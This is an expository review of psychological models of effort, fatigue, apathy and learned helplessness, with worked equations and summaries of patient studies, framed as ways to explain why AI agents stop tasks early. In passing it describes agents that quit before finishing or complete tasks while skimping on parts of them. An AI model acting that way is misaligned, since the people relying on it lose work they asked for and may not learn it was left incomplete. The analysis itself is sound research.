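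For physical effort, a cost that rises more steeply as effort increases is the best-supported choice, and the parabola is a reasonable default because it needs only one parameter. The shape for mental effort is less certain. According to *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* (Massar, Csathó and Van der Linden, 2018), it is still under debate whether any single function can capture it.

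### From value to choice

People don't always give the same answer to the same offer, so a model also needs a rule that turns value into a probability of accepting. With a parabolic cost, the rule that Mehrhof and Nord used is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(b + rR - eE^2)\bigr)}$$

where $r$ is the person's reward sensitivity, $e$ is their effort sensitivity and $b$ is their acceptance bias, a general tendency to accept or reject effortful offers, whatever their reward or effort. When the sum $b + rR - eE^2$ is zero, the person accepts half the time.

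Suppose someone has $r = 0.5$, $e = 5$ and $b = 0$, and gets an offer of 10 credits for exerting 80% of maximal force. The sum is $0.5 \times 10 - 5 \times 0.64 = 1.8$, which gives an 86% chance of accepting. Three other people each differ from this one in a single parameter.

| Person | R = 10, E = 0.8 | R = 4, E = 0.2 | R = 20, E = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (r = 0.5, e = 5, b = 0) | 86% | 86% | over 99% |
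| Less sensitive to reward (r = 0.2) | 23% | 65% | 69% |
| More sensitive to effort (e = 10) | 20% | 83% | 97% |
| Lower acceptance bias (b = −3) | 23% | 23% | 98% |

All three people turn down the original offer about four times in five, so an experimenter who saw only those refusals couldn't tell them apart. They respond differently to the easy offer of 4 credits. The person who dislikes effort usually accepts because the task takes so little effort, the person with low reward sensitivity accepts less often, and the person with a low acceptance bias still refuses most of the time. Doubling the payment for the hard offer has less effect on the person with low reward sensitivity than on the other two, who return almost to normal.

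A single refusal rate isn't enough to identify the cause of the refusals. The experimenter has to vary reward and effort independently and measure how the refusal rate changes. The same is true of an agent's rate of early stops on a single set of tasks.

Even a full set of offers may not be enough to estimate every parameter separately. Valton and colleagues found that their linear and quadratic effort terms were largely interchangeable, and they had to fix the linear one at a value from an earlier group of volunteers. Researchers usually check for this problem by simulating choices from known parameters and testing whether the fitting procedure recovers those parameters. Mehrhof and Nord ran this check. They also tested 30 people twice, about a week apart, and found moderate to excellent agreement between the two sets of estimates.

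Acceptance bias needs the most careful interpretation because it reflects anything that affects every offer equally. A low value could mean that someone finds the handgrip unpleasant, is bored or wants to go home. A high value could mean that they want to please the experimenter. Fitting the model shows that a person refuses offers in general, but not why.

The rule covers offers that people take or leave. Often they can also choose how hard to work, as an agent does when it completes a task but skimps on parts of it. In Pessiglione's model of the handgrip test, where payment is proportional to force, the value of squeezing with a share $F$ of maximal force is

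$$V(F) = (1+k_rR)F - k_c\frac{F}{1-F}(1+k_fT)$$

where $T$ is the number of trials so far and the three $k$ terms are sensitivities to reward, effort and fatigue. The benefit grows steadily with force, but the cost shoots up as force approaches its maximum. Setting the slope of $V$ to zero gives the best force:

$$F^* = 1-\sqrt{\frac{k_c(1+k_fT)}{1+k_rR}}$$

With $k_r = 0.3$ and $k_c = 1$, a fresh participant should use 50% of maximal force for 10 euros and 75% for 50 euros. If $k_f = 0.01$, the best force for 10 euros drops to 29% after 100 trials. In this model, people normally give less than full effort because they weigh costs against benefits, and no finite payment makes maximal force worthwhile.

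### Why mental effort should cost anything

It is less obvious why people avoid mental effort, such as doing sums or proofreading, than why they avoid physical effort, which uses energy and makes muscles sore. An older explanation is that mental work also uses up a limited supply of energy, perhaps glucose, and that people stop because they are running out.

*An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban et al., 2013) explains effort without assuming that it uses up a resource that runs out. The mental processes that hold a plan in mind or resist distraction can serve only a few purposes at once, so using them for one task means giving up other uses. The value of the best alternative is the opportunity cost, and people experience it as the feeling of effort. If this is right, a task should feel harder when something more attractive is available, and removing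 that alternative should make it feel easier even if the person gets no rest. Of these explanations, this one is also the easiest to imagine applying to a language model, which has no muscles to tire but does have limited tokens and time.

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, take the cost as given and ask how much mental effort is worth making. Their theory concerns cognitive control, the mechanisms that keep someone pursuing a goal despite distraction or habit. A standard example is the Stroop task, in which a person sees a word such as GREEN printed in red and has to name the colour of the print. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the colour takes control. The person has to choose what to direct control at and how strongly. The expected value of a choice is

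$$\text{EVC} = \sum_i P(\text{outcome}_i \mid \text{signal}, \text{state}) \times \text{Value}(\text{outcome}_i) - \text{Cost}(\text{signal})$$

where the signal is the kind and strength of control, and the state is the person's current situation. The cost rises with the strength of the signal.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points. Light concentration gives a 60% chance of success at a cost of 1 point, so its value is 5. Intense concentration gives a 90% chance at a cost of 3 points, so its value is 6, and it is the better choice. If a correct answer is worth only 5 points, the values fall to 2 and 1.5, and light concentration is better. Light concentration is also better at the original 10 points if intense concentration raises the chance of success only to 70%. So a person may put in little effort because the reward is small or because trying harder barely helps. Frömer, Lin and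 colleagues (2021) tested both predictions in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* and found that people used more cognitive control when it earned more and when it had more influence on the outcome.

People avoid tasks that need a lot of control, and will sometimes give up money to do so, which shows that effort has a cost. But the theory is compatible with several explanations of where that cost comes from, including opportunity cost.

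Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, put a price on time. In their model, an animal pressing a lever for food chooses how quickly to act as well as what to do. Acting fast is tiring, but acting slowly delays the next reward and every reward after it. In a simple version, an action that takes time $\tau$ has the cost

$$\frac{v}{\tau} + \rho\tau$$

where $v$ is the price of speed and $\rho$ is the average rate at which rewards have been coming in. The cost is lowest at $\tau = \sqrt{v/\rho}$, so if rewards come four times as often, the animal should act twice as fast. An animal that has become slow may therefore be responding sensibly to poor surroundings in which little is lost by waiting.

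Niv and colleagues also proposed that the background level of dopamine signals the average reward rate. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested this in healthy people and found that dopamine affected vigor regardless of opportunity cost. This result counts against the proposed role of dopamine more than against the idea that time spent on a task has an opportunity cost.

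Several of these costs can apply at once. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* (2019) combines limited energy, opportunity costs and limits on how much the brain can process at one time, and adds that the processing units weaken with use. *When do we experience effort?* (2026) argues instead that costs don't explain the feeling of effort at all. Even if the feeling has another source, a model of choice could still be right, because it needs only a cost that changes what people do.

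### Fatigue as a growing cost

Müller and colleagues studied how the cost of a given effort changes as people work. They first asked 36 people to choose between gripping for 2 to 10 credits and resting for 1 credit, in a session where only a random tenth of the choices had to be carried out. Participants accepted each of the nine better offers at least 95% of the time. The main session used only those nine offers, over 216 trials, and participants had to carry out every choice. There were no breaks, so they could rest only by turning down an offer. As the session went on, people increasingly turned down offers that they had almost always accepted before.

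Participants became less willing to do the work while they could still do it. They reached the required force on more than 96.8% of attempts, and the researchers had chosen forces too low to cause much muscle pain.

In the model that fitted best, fatigue multiplies the effort cost:

$$V_t = R_t - (RF_t + UF_t)\,k\,E_t^2$$

Recoverable fatigue, $RF$, and unrecoverable fatigue, $UF$, both start at 0.5. $RF$ grows by $\alpha E$ after each effort and shrinks by $\delta$ for each second of rest, but never falls below 0.5. $UF$ grows by $\theta E$ after each effort and does not shrink during the session.

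Suppose a person with $k = 0.1$ is repeatedly offered a reward of 4 for an effort of 4 (on the model's scale), while resting is worth 1. At first the offer is worth $4 - 1 \times 0.1 \times 16 = 2.4$, so working is better. If $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\theta = 0.005$, each squeeze adds 0.1 to total fatigue. After nine squeezes the total is 1.9 and the offer is worth 0.96, slightly less than resting. With $\delta = 0.04$, a five-second rest lowers fatigue to 1.7 and raises the offer's value to 1.28, so the person goes back to work. As unrecoverable fatigue builds, the pauses have to get longer or more frequent. After 44 squeezes, no amount of rest within the session makes this offer better than resting.

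Models with no fatigue, or only one kind of fatigue, fitted the choices less well. Participants still responded to reward and effort in the last 27 trials, so they had not begun to answer at random. But Müller and colleagues say that later studies are still needed to separate fatigue from boredom, opportunity cost and time spent on the task. Derosiere and colleagues used a simpler term, in which the effort cost changes with the trial number, so a person who refused every offer would tire as much as one who accepted them all. An experiment that gave people equal time but different amounts of work would show which model was more accurate.

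Other studies support the idea that work makes further work more costly. *Neural mechanisms underlying the effects of physical fatigue on effort-based choice* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that the subjective cost of effort rose after tiring exertion. In *Computational signatures of exertion and rest* (Müller, Milton and colleagues, 2026), 41 people rated how hard each squeeze felt instead of choosing their efforts. Their ratings for the same force rose over the session, and a model with both kinds of fatigue described the ratings best. However, if fatigue multiplies the cost of effort, the ratings should rise more for heavy squeezes than for light ones, and a separate statistical analysis found no sign of this.

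Most of this evidence comes from gripping and pulling tasks, but Massar and colleagues describe an older experiment on mental work, in which people looked for a fault in an electrical circuit. They could check several circuits, which took more effort, or check just one and accept a higher risk of error. Tired participants chose the riskier option more often than rested ones. They were still doing the task, so recording only whether they had given up would have missed the change.

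### When people choose the harder task

People climb mountains and do crosswords for fun, which seems to contradict the theory that effort lowers the value of a task. Psychologists call this the effort paradox. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* considers two possible explanations. A task that looks harder may not be harder for the person who chooses it, or the person may find it harder and not mind.

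To test them, the researchers let people choose repeatedly between an easy and a difficult task. They measured the difficult task's objective cost as the extra time people took to do it, and its subjective cost as the reward people would give up to avoid it. Most participants strongly preferred the easy task. Some sometimes chose the difficult one, especially when the possible reward increased, and the objective cost predicted who would do this. That supports the first reply, at least for short laboratory tasks.

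It probably doesn't account for the mountaineer, who knows that the climb is hard. A researcher can still fit the model to this case by adding the satisfaction of the climb to the reward, much as Pessiglione allows for people who squeeze harder to show off. But if researchers infer a high effort cost from every refusal and a hidden reward from every choice of a hard task, no behaviour could count against the theory. The explanation is useful only when they measure the cost or the reward separately from the choice they are trying to explain.

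## Competing explanations of apathy

Doctors also have to work out why someone has stopped making an effort. Apathy, the loss of self-started, goal-directed behaviour, often accompanies Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, stroke, depression and schizophrenia. Researchers have given many of these patients effort tasks to find out what has changed, but have reached conflicting conclusions.

*Characterization of reward and effort mechanisms in apathy* (Bonnelle, Veromann and colleagues, 2015) divides apathy into three forms. People with emotional apathy show little feeling or concern, those with cognitive apathy have trouble planning what to do, and those with behavioural apathy start few activities without a prompt. Most effort experiments concern the behavioural form.

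### Conditions that resemble apathy

Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease gardens less than he used to. If he never thinks of starting but goes out readily when his wife suggests it, he is probably apathetic. If he still goes out but gets no pleasure from it, he has anhedonia, a loss of interest or enjoyment. A depressed man might stay indoors because he feels sad and hopeless, and a man with fatigue might start every morning but be exhausted after ten minutes. If his hands are too stiff to hold a spade, he can't garden even if he wants to. The same patient can have several of these problems at once.

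Experiments can partly separate these explanations. Bonnelle and colleagues describe patients with apathy after damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start actions. When more money was at stake, the patients' skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, rose, but they squeezed a handgrip barely harder. They apparently still cared about the money, which is evidence against anhedonia as the explanation.

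Depression and apathy often occur together, but they affect effort differently. Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson’s disease*, found that patients with low mood accepted 76% of offers to work for money and other patients accepted 75%. Apathetic patients accepted fewer offers than patients without apathy. Fatigue and weakness don't easily explain this difference, because patients' choices did not change as the session went on, and those with and without apathy reached the required force on more than 95% of the offers they accepted.

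### What each explanation predicts

There are at least six explanations of apathy, and each predicts a different pattern of behaviour.

| Explanation | What an experimenter should see |
|---|---|
| Weak response to reward | Higher pay persuades the patient less than it persuades other people |
| Excessive effort cost | The patient mostly refuses hard offers and accepts easy ones normally |
| Low acceptance bias | The patient is less willing to accept any offer, whatever its pay or effort |
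| Altered opportunity cost | The patient's speed depends unusually on how much reward waiting would lose |
| Failure to generate options or start acting | The patient chooses normally between offers but does little when nobody makes one |
| Weak expectations about results | Making an action's result clearer helps more than raising the pay |

Most patient studies can test only the first three, because they make the patient an offer and wait for an answer. The offer supplies both an idea of what to do and a prompt to do it. *Understanding disrupted motivation in Parkinson's disease through a value-based decision-making lens* (Le Heron, Morris and Manohar, 2025) divides goal-directed behaviour into generating options, choosing one, persevering with it and learning from the result. The man who gardens only when his wife suggests it might do well on a test of choosing.

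### Parkinson's disease and dopamine

People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation and movement, and take drugs that restore some of its effects. If apathy were just a shortage of dopamine, the drugs should reverse its effects on choice. Le Heron and colleagues (2018) tested this by comparing 39 patients, 21 of them apathetic, on their usual drugs and after a night without them. They also compared the patients with 32 healthy people of similar age.

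In this "apple-gathering" task, each offer showed a tree with between 1 and 15 apples, each worth a penny. A bar on the trunk showed the force needed to win them, from 10% to 80% of the person's maximum. Each person saw all 36 combinations of apples and force five times, and refusing an offer took as long as accepting it.

While taking their medication, apathetic patients accepted 10 percentage points fewer offers than the other patients, who did not differ significantly from healthy people. The apathetic patients mainly refused low rewards, especially when the work was easy. When the reward was high, they accepted hard work as readily as the others.

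The drugs raised acceptance by an average of 6 percentage points, mainly for hard offers with high rewards, and did so whether or not a patient was apathetic. They also made patients squeeze harder than necessary, while apathy had no effect on the strength of the squeeze. Apathy and a shortage of dopamine therefore affect different choices, so a shortage alone probably doesn't explain apathy. The 2025 review cautions that the dose doctors set to control movement may not be right for the brain circuits that govern motivation.

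Le Heron and colleagues conclude that apathetic patients respond weakly to reward, but the patients look more like someone with a low acceptance bias, who usually refuses small rewards even for easy work but accepts hard work for large ones. In the choice rule, someone with low reward sensitivity still turns down many hard offers when the reward is large, which does not fit these patients well. A low bias can't be the whole explanation, because it would leave sensitivity to effort unchanged, and the apathetic patients were less sensitive to effort than the others.

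### Small vessel disease

Saleh, Le Heron and colleagues (2021), in *Apathy in small vessel cerebrovascular disease is associated with deficits*, gave the same task to 82 people with damage to the brain's smallest blood vessels. The more apathetic patients accepted fewer offers, while depression made no difference to how many they accepted. As in Parkinson's disease, apathetic patients tended to refuse offers with low rewards, but here they also tended to refuse those that required hard work.

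The researchers then analysed how long decisions took, using a drift diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence for and against an offer until there is enough to decide. The drift rate $V$ is how quickly the evidence builds towards accepting, and the boundary $a$ is how much evidence the person needs. For someone who starts out neutral, a simplified version is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2Va}}, \qquad V = v_0 + v_rR - v_eE^2$$

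This is the earlier choice rule with a boundary added. The baseline $v_0$ corresponds to the acceptance bias, and $v_r$ and $v_e$ are the sensitivities to reward and effort.

Patients who were more depressed had a higher boundary. For an attractive offer with $V = 0.5$, raising the boundary $a$ from 1 to 2 raises the chance of acceptance from 73% to 88%. For an unattractive offer with $V = -0.5$, the same change lowers the chance from 27% to 12%. So a cautious person takes longer and chooses more consistently, but does not necessarily refuse more offers.

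More apathetic patients had a lower baseline, and the size of the reward affected their drift rate more. Apathy did not significantly change the effect of effort on the drift rate, although the simpler analysis of choices had found an aversion to hard work. The support for an excessive effort cost therefore depends on which analysis is used.

The result for reward is confusing because Saleh and colleagues also describe apathetic patients as less sensitive to reward. They mean that small rewards do little to motivate these patients. But if someone ignores small rewards and works normally for large ones, the size of the reward matters more to them than to other people, so a model may give them a *higher* reward sensitivity. Bonnelle and colleagues found the same pattern in 50 healthy people who squeezed a handgrip for 10 pence or £1. The more apathetic people squeezed less hard overall, but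 increased their force more for the larger reward. Lowering $r$ in the choice rule to represent "insensitive to reward" may therefore change it in the wrong direction.

### Different diseases, different patterns

*Apathy, effort-based decisions and brain integrity in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases* (Morris, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) used the apple-gathering task to compare the two diseases. The participants were 37 people with probable Alzheimer's disease or milder memory impairment, 51 people with Parkinson's disease and 21 healthy people. Caregivers rated the patients' apathy. In both patient groups, small rewards motivated the more apathetic patients less. But greater apathy was associated with more sensitivity to high effort in Parkinson's disease and with less sensitivity to effort in the Alzheimer's group.

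The drift diffusion model supported this difference. In Parkinson's disease, less motivated patients moved more quickly towards refusing as effort changed, but the Alzheimer's group showed no such relationship. Across all participants, more apathetic people also started closer to refusing, before they had weighed the offer. Saleh and colleagues had looked for this starting bias in small vessel disease but not found it.

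The new result also conflicts with the 2018 study, in which apathetic Parkinson's patients were less sensitive to effort. The patients may have differed, because those in the newer study were candidates for deep brain stimulation, a surgical treatment. The earlier researchers also rated apathy by interviewing patients, while the later ones asked caregivers. *Apathy and effort‐based decision‐making in Alzheimer's disease and subjective cognitive impairment* shows that apathy ratings can depend on who gives them. People worried about their memory reported more apathy than people with Alzheimer's disease did. But relatives and others who knew the Alzheimer's patients rated them as more apathetic than the patients rated themselves.

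Brain scans do not show which explanation is right. *The anatomy of apathy* (2017) reviewed scans across several disorders and found that apathy was consistently associated with disruption of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, the ventral striatum and connected regions. These regions help weigh rewards against effort, so disrupting them could plausibly weaken the response to reward in one patient and make effort weigh more heavily in another.

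Apathy may also look different outside a handgrip task. In *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort*, Kim, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked 158 people aged 60 to 90 to rate everyday activities, such as going to the park, on 19 qualities. Participants then chose which of two activities they would be more likely to do. Perceived effort had a stronger influence on the choices of more apathetic people, while reward had its usual influence. The 2018 study in Parkinson's disease found the reverse. The participants in the 2026 study were mostly healthy and their choices were hypothetical, but deciding whether to go to the park is closer to what apathetic people find difficult than squeezing a handgrip for small payments.

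### The cost of waiting

An apathetic person might be slow to act because they judge differently how much they lose by waiting. Nair, Niyogi and colleagues (2021), in *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy*, tested this with a fishing game in which people could press a key to catch a fish whenever they liked. The price of fish changed every 12 or 13 seconds, and players lost more by waiting when it was high. Nothing on the screen told players to act, so the game tested self-started action better than a task that presents a series of offers.

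Everyone tended to press faster when fish were worth more. Among 21 young adults in the laboratory, the more apathetic ones changed speed more with the fish's value, slowing down for less valuable fish, while highly motivated people kept a similar speed for all fish. In a second experiment, this relationship was not clear across the 90 online players as a group. The researchers then divided them by age and found it in the 45 younger adults but not in the 45 older ones. None of the players had clinical apathy.

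The experiment has a further problem as a test of opportunity cost, because a higher price also makes each key press more rewarding. To separate the two effects, the researchers sometimes made the fishing rod break. Repairing it earned nothing and took time away from fishing. People repaired it faster in the version of the game where their catch was worth more real money, so opportunity cost did affect them. But the size of this effect was not clearly related to apathy. As an explanation of apathy, an unusual response to small rewards therefore fits the results better than an altered sense of opportunity cost.

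### Weak expectations about results

Williams and Rowe (2025), in *Apathy as a failure of active inference*, propose that action seems unnecessary to an apathetic person. In all the earlier explanations, the person instead finds action unattractive, or fails to think of it or begin it. Active inference is a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or move the body to make it come true. Someone reaching for a cup predicts the feeling of holding it while their hand is still empty, and the movement removes the mismatch.

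Whether the person moves depends on the prediction's precision, which is roughly the brain's confidence in it. If the prediction is weak, the evidence from the empty hand overrides it and the arm stays still. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* demonstrated this with a simulated agent that had learned to control a car and lost its confident behaviour as the precision of its expectations fell. Williams and Rowe argue that weak predictions make acting and doing nothing seem to lead to much the same result, so an apathetic person sees little need to act.

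Researchers can estimate precision from the way people misjudge their own performance. In the simplest model, a person combines the expected result $\mu$ with the result $x$ that their senses report, giving each a weight equal to its precision:

$$\text{perceived result} = \frac{\pi_\mu\,\mu + \pi_x\,x}{\pi_\mu + \pi_x}$$

Suppose someone aims for 100 and reaches 80. If the expectation and the senses are equally precise, the person perceives 90. If the expectation is only a quarter as precise as the senses, they perceive 84. A person with less precise expectations therefore judges the result more accurately.

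*Apathy Is Associated With Reduced Precision of Prior Beliefs About Action Outcomes* (Hezemans, Wolpe and Rowe, 2020) used this approach with 47 healthy adults. Participants generally thought they had landed closer to the target than they had, and the more apathetic ones had less precise expectations. *Apathy as a Loss of Prior Precision on Action Outcomes* (Williams, Naessens and colleagues) found the same relationship in 50 more healthy adults. Its data were 12 times as likely with this relationship as without it.

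This is fairly good evidence that weak expectations and apathy occur together, but it does not show that weak expectations cause apathy. *Noradrenergic deficits contribute to apathy in Parkinson's disease* tested the effect of increasing the brain's supply of noradrenaline with the drug atomoxetine. The results suggest that patients with significant apathy might benefit from such treatment, but the study was not a clinical trial and did not focus on whether patients did more in daily life. It also leaves open how the theory fits with the stages of weighing reward against effort. Weak expectations could be why small rewards motivate apathetic people so little, in which case the two explanations would be compatible.

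### Why studies of depression disagree

Two careful studies of effort in depression reached different conclusions. *Elevated Effort Cost Identified by Computational Modeling as a Distinctive Feature* (Vinckier, Jaffre and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people. Most of the patients were in hospital, and their treatments varied. In one task, participants squeezed a handgrip for pretend stakes of 1 cent to 20 euros, and earned more the harder they squeezed. In another, they compared the values of digits printed in misleading sizes. On the handgrip task, the fitted effort cost was 0.108 for patients and 0.028 for healthy people. On the mental task, it was 0.014 for patients and 0.009 for healthy people. Sensitivity to money did not differ significantly between the groups in either task.

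The patients also found everyday efforts, such as climbing five floors or filling in a form, more unpleasant than healthy people did. They valued rewards and punishments much as healthy people did, so it is unlikely that they judged everything more negatively.

Valton and colleagues gave the apple-gathering task to 41 people who were depressed, 46 who had recovered, 36 healthy relatives of depressed people and 57 healthy people with no family history of depression. None were taking medication. The currently and formerly depressed people accepted fewer offers and had a lower acceptance bias than the two healthy groups combined, but sensitivity to reward and effort hardly differed. The result for current depression is weaker than this combined comparison suggests, because the currently depressed group's bias was significantly lower than that of the relatives but not that of the people with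 no family history.

The models may account for part of the disagreement. Suppose depression adds a fixed cost $c$ to any effort, however small. In the choice rule, the sum that decides whether someone accepts becomes

$$b + rR - (c + eE^2) = (b-c) + rR - eE^2$$

A cost that is the same at every level of effort would appear as a lower acceptance bias in Valton and colleagues' model. In Vinckier and colleagues' ratings, it would appear as a higher effort cost, because climbing stairs and filling in forms would both seem worse. The two teams could be describing the same change under different names.

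This does not explain the handgrip results, because a fixed cost of starting should not affect how hard someone squeezes once they have started. But Vinckier and colleagues' model of those squeezes has no acceptance bias, so any general reluctance would have to show up in another parameter, perhaps as a higher effort cost or a lower estimate of what the person can do. The patients' estimated maximum force was lower, at 326 newtons against 443, although their muscles were about the same size. This makes it less certain that the model separates unwilling patients from unable ones, as it is meant to.

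Valton and colleagues' model could also have hidden a difference, because they gave every participant the same linear effort cost. If depression changed that cost, the change would have to appear elsewhere in the model, perhaps in the acceptance bias. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because they also analyzed the raw choices without the model and found no sign that depressed people reacted more strongly to harder offers.

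The patients differed too. Vinckier and colleagues' patients were mostly severely ill, and severe depression might raise effort costs even if milder depression does not. Medication is a less likely explanation because effort costs were higher across the different treatments, although the subgroups were small.

The best evidence that it matters which patients are studied comes from *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*. The study tested 31 depressed and 31 non-depressed people with Parkinson's disease, 34 people with depression alone and 29 healthy people on the apple-gathering task. The depressed Parkinson's patients had markedly lower reward sensitivity than every other group. The task and the fitted model were the same for every group, so neither can explain the difference. Drugs that restore dopamine improved reward sensitivity in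 Parkinson's patients without depression but not in those with it.

To find out how much the tasks and models matter, researchers would need to give the same patients both kinds of task and fit a model with both a fixed cost of starting and a cost that rises with effort. Even that might not produce a single effort cost for each patient. Vinckier and colleagues found no significant correlation between how unpleasant patients said they found everyday efforts and the effort costs inferred from their performance. With so few patients, the study could have missed a correlation, but people's reports about effort may be partly separate from how effort affects their behavior.

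### Choosing a model to borrow

Researchers do not agree on a model of apathy, so anyone applying one to an AI agent has to choose among several explanations. The choice affects both the diagnosis and the remedy. If an agent stops early because of an effort cost, making the work easier should help. If it fails to start the next step on its own, a message telling it to continue may be enough. If it has only weak expectations of what further work would achieve, clearer evidence of progress might help more than either.

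A researcher who fits only an effort-cost model will probably find an effort cost, because the model has no other parameter to account for a general tendency to stop. A better approach is to fit several of these models to the same runs and see which one best predicts new runs. In some of the runs, the agent should have to find its own next step. The researcher should also report the pattern of behaviour alongside the fitted parameters, since even "low reward sensitivity" can mean opposite things in two studies of apathy.

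## How repeated failure can end effort

The models of apathy mostly describe people who know how much effort a task takes and what reward it brings. People and animals can also stop because earlier attempts failed and they expect the next one to fail too. The best-known example is learned helplessness, in which people or animals that have experienced outcomes they could not change later fail to act even when acting would work. AI agents often experience failure on long tasks, such as crashed programs and rejected drafts, so something similar could explain some of their early stops.

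### Experiments with yoked dogs

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) gave 16 dogs 64 electric shocks each while they were strapped into a harness. Eight of these dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The other eight had panels that did nothing, and each of their shocks lasted as long as the first group's average for that shock. Researchers call the second group yoked because the first group's actions determined when its shocks ended. A third group of eight dogs received no shocks in the harness.

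The researchers then tested every dog in a box with two compartments. Dogs that had been in the harness waited a day first. The lights dimmed ten seconds before a shock began, and the dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping over a barrier.

| Group | Average failures to escape in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Could end the earlier shocks | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
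| No earlier shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The two shocked groups had received equivalent shocks, so control over them must have made the difference. The yoked dogs usually stopped pressing in the harness after about 30 shocks, which made sense because pressing did nothing. But most were also passive in the box, where jumping would have worked. When the researchers retested the six worst-affected dogs a week later, five still failed every time.

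In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before they received inescapable shocks in the harness. In the harness, they pressed the useless panels more than dogs without this experience did, and they still escaped normally when returned to the box. Dogs that had first received inescapable shocks in the box were not protected in this way, so the protection came from having had control rather than from getting used to shocks.

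Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. Relief was just as likely when they acted as when they did not:

$$P(\text{relief} \mid \text{action}) = P(\text{relief} \mid \text{no action})$$

A dog that expects its actions to keep having no effect on the shock has little reason to act. It may also have more trouble learning that action now works. Yoked dogs occasionally jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but went back to enduring it on later trials. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) relieved the problem by repeatedly forcing dogs to make the movement that ended the shock.

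Learned helplessness does not require pain. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that people exposed to either inescapable noise or insoluble problems were later worse at escaping noise and solving anagrams. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, reviewed this and other evidence that uncontrollable events affect motivation, thinking and emotion. Of these experiments, the ones with insoluble problems are closest to an AI agent's situation.

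### Why the theory changed

Maier and Seligman reversed their theory in 2016. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, explain that the original version had trouble with several findings. One was that helplessness usually wore off within two or three days, which is odd if the animal has learned a general lesson about its own powers. (Seligman and Maier had suggested that an emotional reaction to the box might explain why their dogs still failed after a week.)

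In the revised theory, passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged shock, but an animal can learn that it has control. Shock strongly activates a group of serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, and these cells make the animal passive and fearful. If the animal can end the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and reduces the cells' activity.

The best evidence comes from experiments that compared rats that could stop shocks by turning a wheel with yoked rats, which received the same shocks but could not control them. When researchers switched off the medial prefrontal cortex during the shocks, the rats with control still learned to turn the wheel normally, but later they were as helpless as yoked rats. When researchers instead activated this region in yoked rats, those rats later escaped shocks normally.

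Most of this work used male rats. Female rats learn to turn the wheel just as well, but having control does not protect them from helplessness, so acting successfully is not always enough to prevent it. Females seem to learn the movement as a habit, without tracking whether it ends the shock. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, control protected females too.

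For the original theory to apply to an AI agent, the agent would have to learn from its failures that further work is pointless, whereas the revised theory would need the agent to have a default tendency to stop, which success normally suppresses. A language model has no brainstem to produce this tendency, but training might produce it.

### Helplessness as a belief about control

Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry*, treat helplessness as a prior, which is a belief that someone brings to a situation before seeing any evidence there. The belief concerns how reliably an action produces the same outcome. If someone has chosen action $a$ a total of $N(a)$ times and received reward $r$ on $N(r,a)$ of them, their predicted chance of receiving $r$ next time is

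$$P(r) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+N(a)}\,B(r)+\frac{N(r,a)}{\alpha+N(a)}$$

where $B(r)$ is the chance they would give it with no experience. A small $\alpha$ represents a belief in high control, so the person expects past results to repeat. Someone with a very large $\alpha$ ignores past results, because they expect outcomes to vary at random.

Huys and colleagues use the example of a slot machine that has paid 2 points twice and 4 points three times, an average of 3.2. The alternative is an untried machine that might pay anything from 1 to 5, an average of 3. The familiar machine is better with one pull left, but with two, the choice depends on the person's prior belief about how much control they have. Someone who believes in near-total control expects 6.4 points from using the familiar machine twice. If they try the new one and it pays 4 or 5, they can expect the same payout again, and otherwise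 they can go back. That plan is worth $3 + 3.72 = 6.72$ points, so they should explore. Someone who believes they have no control expects 3 points from every pull and gains nothing by exploring.

A helpless person therefore has less reason to find out whether things have changed, and may also have less reason to think hard. In a related model, Lieder, Goodman and Huys found that mental effort is worth more to someone who believes they have more control (*Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*).

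Huys and colleagues tested their model on 17 healthy people and 15 people with depression, who chose between slot machines in 100 imaginary casino rooms. The machines were erratic in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable in the rest. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire chose as if they believed they had less control, and this relationship was much stronger in the reliable rooms. The dogs' difficulty likewise appeared when control became available after a period without it.

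The study was small. The researchers paid the healthy participants but, for ethical reasons, not the depressed ones, which could have affected the participants' choices. They also acknowledge that reliability is only a rough stand-in for control. If every available action leads to the same outcome, a person can predict it perfectly but can't change it.

### A toy model of motivational collapse

A simpler model shows how giving up can sustain itself. Suppose success is worth 10 and each try costs 2. A short-sighted agent considers only the next try and makes it if $10p - 2 \geq 0$, where $p$ is its estimated chance of success. It therefore tries only if $p$ is at least 0.2. The agent's belief about its chances is a beta distribution, Beta($a$, $b$), and $p$ is the average of that distribution, $a/(a+b)$. Each success adds 1 to $a$ and each failure adds 1 to $b$.

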